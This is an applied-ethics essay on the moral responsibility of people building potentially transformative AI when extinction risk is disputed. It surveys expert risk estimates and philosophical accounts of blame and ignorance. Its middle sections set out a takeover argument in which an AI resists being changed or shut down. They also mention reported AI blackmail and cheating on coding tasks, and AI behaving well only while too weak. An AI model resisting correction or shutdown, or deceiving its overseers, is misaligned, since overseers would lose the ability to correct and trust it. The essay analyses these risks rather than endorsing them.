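# The moral responsibility of people who build potentially transformative AI when the risk is disputed

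## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think their work could lead to human extinction. Others at the same companies consider that fear baseless, and many have not looked into it. This raises a question in applied ethics about how far each of them is to blame for the risk they take with other people's lives, and for any harm that results, when informed people disagree about whether there is much risk.

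The disagreement became very public in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned about the whole industry. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that senior colleagues who had stayed endorsed the warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high" in a video described in The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*.

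Others who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind told the BBC they found such warnings unconvincing, and some replied "Lol". The Albanian news site Mesazhi retold the BBC's interviews in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*. In them, Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that end in people's deaths. All of these people chose to speak, so their statements show that both views exist among builders but provide very little evidence of how common each is.

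### Transformative AI and its builders

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky explained it in 2016 in the organization's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, with examples such as systems that outperform people in a wide range of jobs or make major contributions to science.

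The bar for transformative AI, a change "comparable to the industrial revolution", is higher than it sounds. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticized the comparison as vague, calling it far from obvious what such a change would amount to. The vagueness matters little for judging builders, because the moral question depends on whether a system could do harm on that scale and hardly at all on where the threshold lies.

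Many of the warnings concern the extreme case, superintelligence, which is AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task. Hubinger rated the risk from current models as low but worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. The catastrophe in dispute is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to AI causing it. These estimates are hard to compare unless they come with a time period. Hubinger's covers ten years, while Nanda's, as reported, has no period attached.

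A builder is anyone whose work helps create potentially transformative AI. This includes executives, researchers and engineers at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It also includes safety researchers there, even though they aim to reduce the danger. Some people are borderline cases. Matuschak (2023), in *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, described reading about AI risk for years while seeing it as "someone else's problem", much like nuclear non-proliferation. Matuschak then began to have ideas for products that would use large language models, and worried that designing them, or even discussing them in public, might make the danger worse. Matuschak did not train the models, but still saw the question as one that could end a career.

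### Four questions about responsibility

"Are the builders responsible?" can mean several things, and people arguing about AI often shift from one meaning to another. One question is whether building transformative AI is wrong, meaning that people should not do it. Another is whether a particular builder is blameworthy, or culpable, meaning that it is fitting to hold the act against that person. Judging the act wrong does not settle whether the person who did it is blameworthy.

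Responsibility can also be forward-looking, meaning a duty to prevent or repair a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) separates this kind of responsibility from blame altogether. In *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023), van de Poel and Sand use the political philosopher Robert Goodin's analysis of the duty. On his account, someone responsible for an outcome must make sure that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and step in when it does not. A person can do all of this and still not achieve the outcome. A safety researcher may have such a duty without having done anything wrong, and so may a government official who has never written code.

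Blameless people can also be responsible for repairing harm. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. The customer may not be to blame for the fall, yet most people think the customer owes the owner something, because otherwise the owner bears the whole loss. If AI caused extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so forward-looking responsibility for the worst outcomes means preventing them.

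Legal liability is separate from moral responsibility. Courts punish attempted murder differently from murder, though the intention may be the same, and strict liability holds people accountable for harms they could not have prevented. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued for keeping legal responsibility apart from moral judgment. In his view, the law exists to give people capable of choice a reason to act in socially responsible ways, not to measure their wickedness. A company may therefore owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault, and an engineer may deserve blame for work that broke no law.

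The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who disagree about what someone ought to do will usually disagree about blame too. Its example is voluntary euthanasia, which one observer condones as mercy and another condemns as murder. The dispute over AI is partly of this kind. But two people can agree that nobody may risk everyone's life for a modest gain and still judge a builder differently, because only one of them thinks the builder is taking that risk.

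### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that a person must meet two conditions to deserve blame. The control condition requires that the person acted freely enough. The epistemic condition concerns what the person knew, believed or could have found out. Some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, but the two are easier to understand separately.

To illustrate control, van de Poel and Sand describe someone who suddenly slaps a friend mid-conversation. The friend can fairly demand an explanation. If the explanation is a seizure caused by a medical condition, blame is inappropriate, but the demand was still reasonable. The person who slapped the friend should also help and call a doctor if the friend is hurt. Likewise, the public can ask AI builders to account for what they are doing before anyone has settled whether they are to blame.

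Philosophers disagree about how much control blame requires, including whether a person must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged that requirement in 1969 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. Jones is considering some act, and Black, who wants him to do it, will interfere with his thinking if he shows any sign of refusing. Jones does it unprompted, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics ask how Black could know in advance what Jones would do. They argue that if earlier causes already fixed the decision, the example assumes that people can be responsible for acts that were bound to happen, which is part of what was in dispute, and that if nothing fixed it, Jones may have had an alternative after all.

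John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew from such cases the idea of guidance control, which requires that an act come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, whether or not the person could have acted otherwise. Most builders have that much control over their own work, since they applied for the job and can usually resign. It is less clear that they control what becomes of the technology. For a consequence that someone personally brings about, Fischer and Ravizza require more than control over the act. They add a condition about knowledge, that the person could reasonably be expected to believe the consequence might follow.

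*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with a standard example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on the belt, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. On the usual view, he is blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it morally significant, what might result from it, and (more controversially) that he had a permissible alternative. Builders know that they are building AI, and most know that they could work elsewhere. They disagree mainly about what might result from it.

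Awareness of consequences can be quite general, and philosophers disagree about how specific it must be for blame. Some hold that a person who injures someone must have foreseen an injury of the kind that occurred, others that it is enough to have thought someone might get hurt. This disagreement bears on a common complaint, which one former OpenAI employee made to the BBC, that warnings of extinction lack detail about how it would happen. The lack of detail is a reason to doubt that the danger is large, but it would not show that a builder who expects disaster without knowing how it would happen lacks the awareness that blame requires.

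Blame also does not require knowledge in the strict sense. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagined a man named Dorfman who buys arsenic and puts it in his wife's tea. The chemist is a notorious liar who often sells sugar as arsenic, so Dorfman believes the tea is poisoned but lacks the good grounds he would need to know it. His belief is true, and his wife dies. Nobody would excuse him because his evidence was poor. By the same reasoning, a lack of proof that AI is dangerous would not by itself excuse a builder who believes that it is.

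Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a pilot who starts to take off without knowing that the gust lock is engaged. This lock keeps a parked plane's control surfaces from moving. If the pilot is to blame for not knowing, the ignorance is culpable and is no excuse. Philosophers disagree deeply about when ignorance is culpable.

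### What blame is, and when it comes apart from wrong and harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) groups definitions of blame by what each treats as essential. Some philosophers define blame as a judgment, for instance that a person has shown ill will. R. Jay Wallace, following P. F. Strawson, thinks it requires an emotion such as resentment, indignation or guilt. T. M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to change one's relationship with them because their conduct has damaged it, perhaps by trusting them less or no longer wishing them well. Others see blame as a form of protest.

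The definitions matter because a person can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. A criminal may recognize that a partner's crime was wrong and still admire the skill of it. An AI researcher might likewise think that a colleague's choices are indefensible and keep having lunch with them. To call a builder blameworthy is to say that blame would be fitting, which leaves open whether anyone ought to express it or whether doing so would do any good.

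The case of John at the light switch shows that a person can be blameless for a wrong act. He hurt Mary for no good reason, so the act was objectively wrong, but if his mistake was not his fault, nobody should hold it against him. A small change to Rosen's story shows the reverse. Suppose the chemist has lied again, and the packet that Mrs. Dorfman's husband believes is poison holds sugar. She drinks the tea and comes to no harm, but he still tried to poison her, and she has good reason to hold that against him. Michael Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji go further and argue that a person can be blameworthy even for a right act, if they believed it was wrong. Philosophers who think blame requires a true belief that the act is wrong reject this.

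When an act is risky, "wrong" can also refer either to how things turn out or to what the evidence supported at the time. If transformative AI arrives and does no harm, building it may still have been wrong given the evidence its builders had. If it ends in catastrophe, some of the people who contributed may have had as good an excuse as John's.

### Four builders

Four hypothetical people do similar work at the same frontier developer. A has carefully studied the arguments about catastrophe and puts the risk at 0.1%. B has never looked into it. C puts the risk at 15% but believes that their own work lowers it. D also puts it at 15% and works there for the pay. These percentages are estimates of the total risk from AI over the same period. Each person's own effect on that risk is a separate quantity, probably very small and, in C's case, negative if C is right.

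To judge A, we need to know whether a sincere and well-researched belief excuses a person if it turns out to be false. We also need to know whether A and C, who may have read the same papers, can both be reasonable when their estimates differ by a factor of 150. Even A's estimate is not obviously negligible, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of eight million.

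B may be the most ordinary of the four. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" what was at stake. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But many of the experts did not know specific AI safety concepts, and the least concerned were the least familiar with them. The survey does not establish whether this unfamiliarity caused the lack of concern or resulted from it, since people who see no danger have little reason to read about it. B's case depends on what a person in that job ought to have found out, and on whether failing to ask is negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

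C resembles Anthropic's staff as Coxon described them, convinced that nobody else will act responsibly and so determined to do it themselves "despite the risk". C knowingly takes part in something that C thinks could kill everyone, and so needs a justification. C might point to the expected benefits, or claim that someone else would build the technology anyway and do it worse. Even if the justification is good, we can still ask who gave C the right to accept such a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

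D does the same work as C and expects the same danger, but lacks C's reason for being there. If the two deserve different judgments, the difference must lie in their motives or in their work's actual effect on the risk. Strawson thought that blame responds above all to the quality of a person's will toward others, which would count against D. But D is one employee among many, and D's departure might change nothing. This raises the questions of how to divide blame among a large group and whether someone with D's beliefs must resign or speak out. The technology may also turn out well, and it is unclear whether D would then still have anything to answer for.

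## What people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Informed people's estimates of AI risk differ as much as A's and C's do, by a factor of a hundred or more. Some of the difference comes from how researchers word the question. The source of the rest matters for blame, because a builder who gets a fact wrong may have an excuse that a builder who gets it right but cares little about the people at risk does not have.

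### Estimates of the risk

The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about the future of AI. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate for 2100 as 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. For 2030, the estimates are 0.08% and 1%.

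Two experts could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about the overall risk if only one of them expects rapid progress. The definition also differs from the one most warnings use. It includes catastrophes that leave seven billion people alive but excludes a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. Other studies use much lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

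The best-known survey dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of these, 2,778, or 15%, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Each respondent saw one of three questions about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The first asked about future AI advances in general and set no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The second asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The third added a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5%.

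The first two answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be likelier than extinction from AI in general, because the second includes the first. No individual was inconsistent, since different people answered each version, but the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have agreed more closely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a much more extreme case, an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

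The gap between the median and the mean shows that a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Even among respondents who thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

An earlier study compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it as a tournament from June to October 2022 and reported the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived.

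| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
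| AI experts | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The table cannot show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because the groups and the questions changed. Estimates also depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used nearly the same wording as AI Impacts to survey the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, and the average estimate before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so their average does not represent the views of any wider group.

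Critics suspect that the AI Impacts survey has a milder form of this problem. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the existential-risk view. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint. In the summer of 2024, they instead asked AI researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 4,260 people in their sample, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs all came up more often.

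That result is less reassuring than it looks. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. A further 4% named alignment and control, which the researchers counted separately. The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts it at 4%.

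AI Impacts has a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated its figures. Its invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups responded at similar rates. But the matching medians also make it harder to say what the 5% means. A researcher who writes 5% but cannot remember ever thinking about the subject may not have believed a minute earlier that their field had a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster, and B might well write 5% too.

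### Whether discussion closes the gap

The two sides seem to disagree even after hearing each other's arguments. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, with 22 participants. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and the worried participants were all specialists. After long discussion, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. Neither side had moved much toward the other. These figures are close to A's and C's, so A and C might well keep their estimates after talking to each other.

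The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So the sceptics were far from sure that AI was safe, and much of the dispute was about whether the danger would arrive this century. The two sides also differed over how much evidence it takes to believe in something that has never happened, and no single fact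 about AI could settle that.

People are often unsure of their own numbers as well. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in the expert panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. A's 0.1% may be a best guess that A would not defend very hard.

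### Facts, values and strategy

People disagree about factual questions, such as whether advanced AI would have harmful aims and whether developers could correct its faults by trial and error. People who agree on these questions may still differ in their values, for instance over how much future generations count and how bad it would be to delay the benefits of AI. They may also disagree about strategy, especially about whether having a careful company at the front of the field lowers the risk.

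These differences matter for blame. A's low estimate is a belief about facts. If it is false, A may have the same kind of excuse as John, who mistook the treadmill button for a light switch, provided A was not careless in forming it. Someone who accepts the 15% and goes ahead because future generations do not matter to them has not made that kind of mistake, but they may have made a moral one. Philosophers disagree about whether moral mistakes excuse the people who make them. C's belief that joining a frontier developer helps is also a belief about facts, but C relies on it to justify taking part in something C already considers dangerous.

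In practice, people mix predictions about what AI will do with judgments about how much each effect matters. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers think the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. A researcher could reach that view by expecting little harm or by caring a lot about the benefits.

### Would advanced AI have harmful aims?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made one of the strongest statements of the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone will die. Developers of modern AI run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares think many different inner motives could produce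 the same good behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but also gave them a love of ice cream that nobody looking at the process beforehand would have guessed. They argue that an AI's mature preferences would be just as hard to predict, and almost certainly not what its makers intended.

Strange preferences are not yet dangerous ones. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning in five steps:

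1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to find it useful to stay in operation and acquire resources.
3. An AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people.
4. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to change it or shut it down, it will resist.
5. By then it will be too capable for them to regain control.

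People can accept some of these steps and doubt others, and moderate doubts about several steps can make the overall probability small. Suppose a catastrophe requires all five steps, and each step's probability is conditional on the earlier ones. Someone who gives each step a 68% chance then gets about 15% for catastrophe, which is C's estimate, while someone who gives each step 25% gets about 0.1%, which is A's. These estimates differ by a factor of 150, though neither person holds an extreme view on any single step. A real estimate would also have to include other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

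The best-known reply to the book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces for training AI to do human jobs. Their financial interest in the answer is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to reject them. Their main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables in place of evidence. The book's online appendix does list cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien.

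They also think the theory is built so that nothing could count against it. If an AI behaves badly, that confirms the theory, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. By that reasoning, they say, a coworker who brings in cookies might be planning to poison everyone, since people can have many motives for sharing food. They think nobody should take that idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

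Barnett and colleagues give a more technical reply to the evolution argument. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they think it is closer to how a person learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will quite predictably come to think so too.

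These are good reasons to reject near-certainty of doom, but they give much less support to an estimate as low as A's. Human-like motives are not obviously safe in a system that nobody can control, because plenty of humans would be dangerous with that much power. The comparison with the coworker is also weaker than it looks, because we trust coworkers with cookies after long experience of coworkers, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues concede that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an unfriendly superintelligence, and they reasonably ask for a theory that makes predictions about present systems. But if the theory makes no such predictions, we are left uncertain, and C's estimate of 15% also reflects uncertainty.

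### Can developers correct their mistakes?

The two sides disagree most directly about whether trial and error can make AI safe. Engineers made cars and planes safe by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence. They argue that developers can test and change an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, but after that their methods have to work the first time, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

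Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them. They add that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw the faults and patched them. The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the faults will show. A system that behaved well only because it was too weak to do otherwise would give no one a reason to correct it during the middle stage. How likely this is remains one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

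It is also unclear how long the middle stage might last. Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, a critical commentary on the company's launch, reported that the founders did not expect AI to do everything a remote worker can until 2040–2045, or superintelligence before 2045. Such forecasts can shift quickly. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that AI would be able to outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047. This shift weakens the case for assuming that there will be decades to learn from mistakes, though it does not refute the founders' forecast.

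The pace of AI progress matters because it determines how much correction is possible. In the 2026 panel, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is some evidence that people will step in, and it partly supports Barnett and colleagues. But the order came after the models' release and applied to systems that people could still switch off, so it doesn't show what would happen with a system that resisted.

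### How much is at stake, and for whom

Even if people agreed on all the facts, they would still disagree about values, such as how much future generations count. About 60 million people die every year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all of these deaths. If only people alive today count, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If future generations count as well, a far smaller reduction is enough, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off in more detail. People who want to build quickly are often thinking of the benefits that delay would postpone. Mechanize, for example, said at its launch that it wanted to bring about the abundance of a fully automated economy as soon as possible.

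Values also affect what people count as a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept the creation of superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI, if it is morally similar to humans. On that view, a future in which such AI holds most of the power might be acceptable. Zvi thinks the founders are happy to hand control of nearly all resources to AI, which he considers a terrible outcome. Both sides could agree on how likely that future is and still give very different estimates of the risk.

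Other critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, think that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now through biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Their objection is partly about priorities and partly a factual claim that one concern crowds out the other. Swoboda and colleagues find the factual claim poorly supported. Some critics also say that warnings of extinction have driven investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. Even if the warnings are a distraction, they could still be true, so a builder who finds the subject overblown still needs some view of how large the risk is.

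### Does a careful company at the front help?

People who agree that the danger is serious disagree just as much about what to do. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. But 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

The sharpest disagreement is between people who want to halt the development of advanced AI and people who want to lead it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10–25%, but he still builds frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable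 and argues that the only acceptable response is a worldwide halt until the technical problems are solved. It argues that it matters little whether the company building superintelligence is careful, because nobody knows how to align it.

But Scher and colleagues also say that a halt by cautious developers alone would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Amodei's defenders could use that estimate to argue that a careful company should stay in the race. Elon Musk has made a cruder version of the argument, saying that the race would go on without him. But the failure of a one-sided halt does not show that joining the race helps. A careful company might set a good example and develop safety methods that others adopt, but it might also push its rivals to move faster, and it could well do both.

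The same uncertainty affects individual jobs. Mechanize's founders previously worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and some people concerned about safety were dismayed when they moved to speeding up automation. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom Zvi quotes, had already warned that safety work can itself speed up automation, even if nobody changes sides. People who publish tests of whether AI can automate AI research, to warn of the danger, are doing much the same thing as they would if they wanted to cause it, because a good test also gives developers a target. If C's job is to write such tests, C could be wrong that the work lowers the risk, even if the 15% estimate is right.

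## When a sincere belief that the work is safe excuses the builder

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send emigrants across the ocean in an old, poorly built ship that has often needed repairs. His doubts about the ship trouble him, because an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that it has come through many storms, that Providence will protect these families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the people who built it. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

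Clifford held the shipowner guilty of his passengers' deaths, however sincere he was, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". On this view, whether a sincere belief that AI is safe excuses a builder depends on how the builder came to hold it.

Clifford judged accusers just as harshly. In his other example, agitators publicly accuse members of a religious group of stealing children from their families. The agitators are sincere, but a commission finds the charges false, and the agitators could easily have discovered this themselves. Someone makes the same mistake if they accuse AI researchers of gambling with everyone's lives without ever asking why many of those researchers think the risk is small.

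The shipowner believed something on weak evidence, and he also talked himself out of his doubts. To see which matters, imagine a second owner who never doubted his ship or thought to have it inspected. Clifford's rule that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence" condemns both men. But many people would hesitate to call the second one guilty, and philosophers disagree about people like him. B, who never looked into the risk, is much like this second owner. A is more like an owner who hired a surveyor and got a good report.

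### The argument that blame is rare

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that the second owner is probably blameless, along with most other people who do wrong. They start from a principle that *Culpability and Ignorance* (Rosen 2003) defends: someone who acts from ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance. This reasonable-sounding principle has surprising results when applied more than once.

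Suppose that B's work is dangerous and B does not know it. By the principle, B is to blame for the work only if B is to blame for not knowing. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so B can be to blame for not knowing only because of something B did or failed to do earlier, such as leaving a colleague's warning unread. Holly Smith called this a benighting act, because it leaves the person in the dark. But if B did not realize that it was wrong to leave the warning unread, B was acting from ignorance then too, and we have to look for a still earlier failure that explains it. The search continues until we find a moment when B did something while fully aware that they should not. If there was no such moment, B is blameless.

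The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the regress argument. Zimmerman concludes from it that much ordinary blame is mistaken, because ignorance rarely begins with an act the person knew was wrong. Rosen adds that even when it does, nobody can be confident that it did, because a person who seems to have acted against their own judgment may have changed their mind at the last moment.

FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that we can often tell when people are doing something they think is wrong. They feel guilty at the time, admit it later, or try to hide it. Some homeowners, for example, know they should check for radon but put it off and hope for the best. A builder who has kept an unread book about AI risk on the desk for a year, and feels a twinge of guilt on seeing it, is also putting off something they think they should do.

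That answer leaves most of the argument intact, including an odd consequence. The argument excuses B, who never thought about the risk, but not a more thoughtful builder who worried about it, resolved to read about it and kept putting it off, because only the second builder knowingly did wrong.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, found a flaw earlier in the argument. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she believes it is sugar, and this false belief excuses her if the mistake is innocent. Alice thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and she spoons it into Bob's coffee anyway. She does not know that it is cyanide either, but she has no false belief to excuse her, so we can blame her without first asking how she came to be unsure.

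This blocks the regress in many cases of neglect. A doctor who forgets to check a patient's chart for allergies knows that doctors have to check, and does not falsely believe that it is unnecessary. Similarly, B surely knows that people should find out whether their work could kill someone, but has never applied this to their own job. Rosen and Zimmerman could reply that B at least vaguely believes that what B is doing is not wrong. But Harman argues that we have to consider everything a person knows and believes, and B also knows enough to see that they ought to check.

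### What we can expect people to find out

On FitzPatrick's own account, people can be to blame for acting on a mistaken moral belief without ever having knowingly done wrong. His example is Mr. Potter, the rich man in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely regards his ruthless business practices as acceptable. FitzPatrick asks what we could reasonably have expected Potter to do to discover his mistake, given his abilities and opportunities. If Potter could have discovered it, and failed to because he was arrogant, lazy, dogmatic or incurious, he is to blame for his ignorance. He has had plenty of opportunity, since his critics live in the same town. He also knows how to test an opinion, since an experienced businessman would not base his market forecasts on the word of a single firm with an interest in the answer, but he has never tested his moral opinions that way.

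AI researchers also have high standards of evidence that they may fail to apply to themselves. They know not to evaluate a model on the data it was trained on, and many would distrust a test result that only the model's seller had checked. A researcher who accepts much weaker evidence that their own work is safe could fail FitzPatrick's test without knowingly doing wrong.

By this test, A has an excuse if the 0.1% estimate is badly wrong, provided that A's study was as careful as it seems. B has no excuse if incuriosity or laziness is why B never looked into the subject. Few people have a better chance to learn about it, since much of the literature is free and some of the people who know it best may work in B's building.

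The philosopher Neil Levy objects that Potter does not see his dismissiveness as a fault, and so sees no reason to change. Levy thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to act on reasons they cannot see. This objection has some force for a person who has never met serious criticism, but much less for B, because many of the warnings about AI come from senior people in B's own field, whose opinion B would take seriously on any other technical question.

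Harman makes a different objection, that FitzPatrick assumes business ethics is not especially hard, so that Potter must have been careless to get it wrong. But plenty of businesspeople have listened to their critics, thought hard and still reached the wrong view. The same can happen with a forecast, so if the risk from AI turns out to be large, that alone will not show that A was careless.

### Failing to notice, and failing to care

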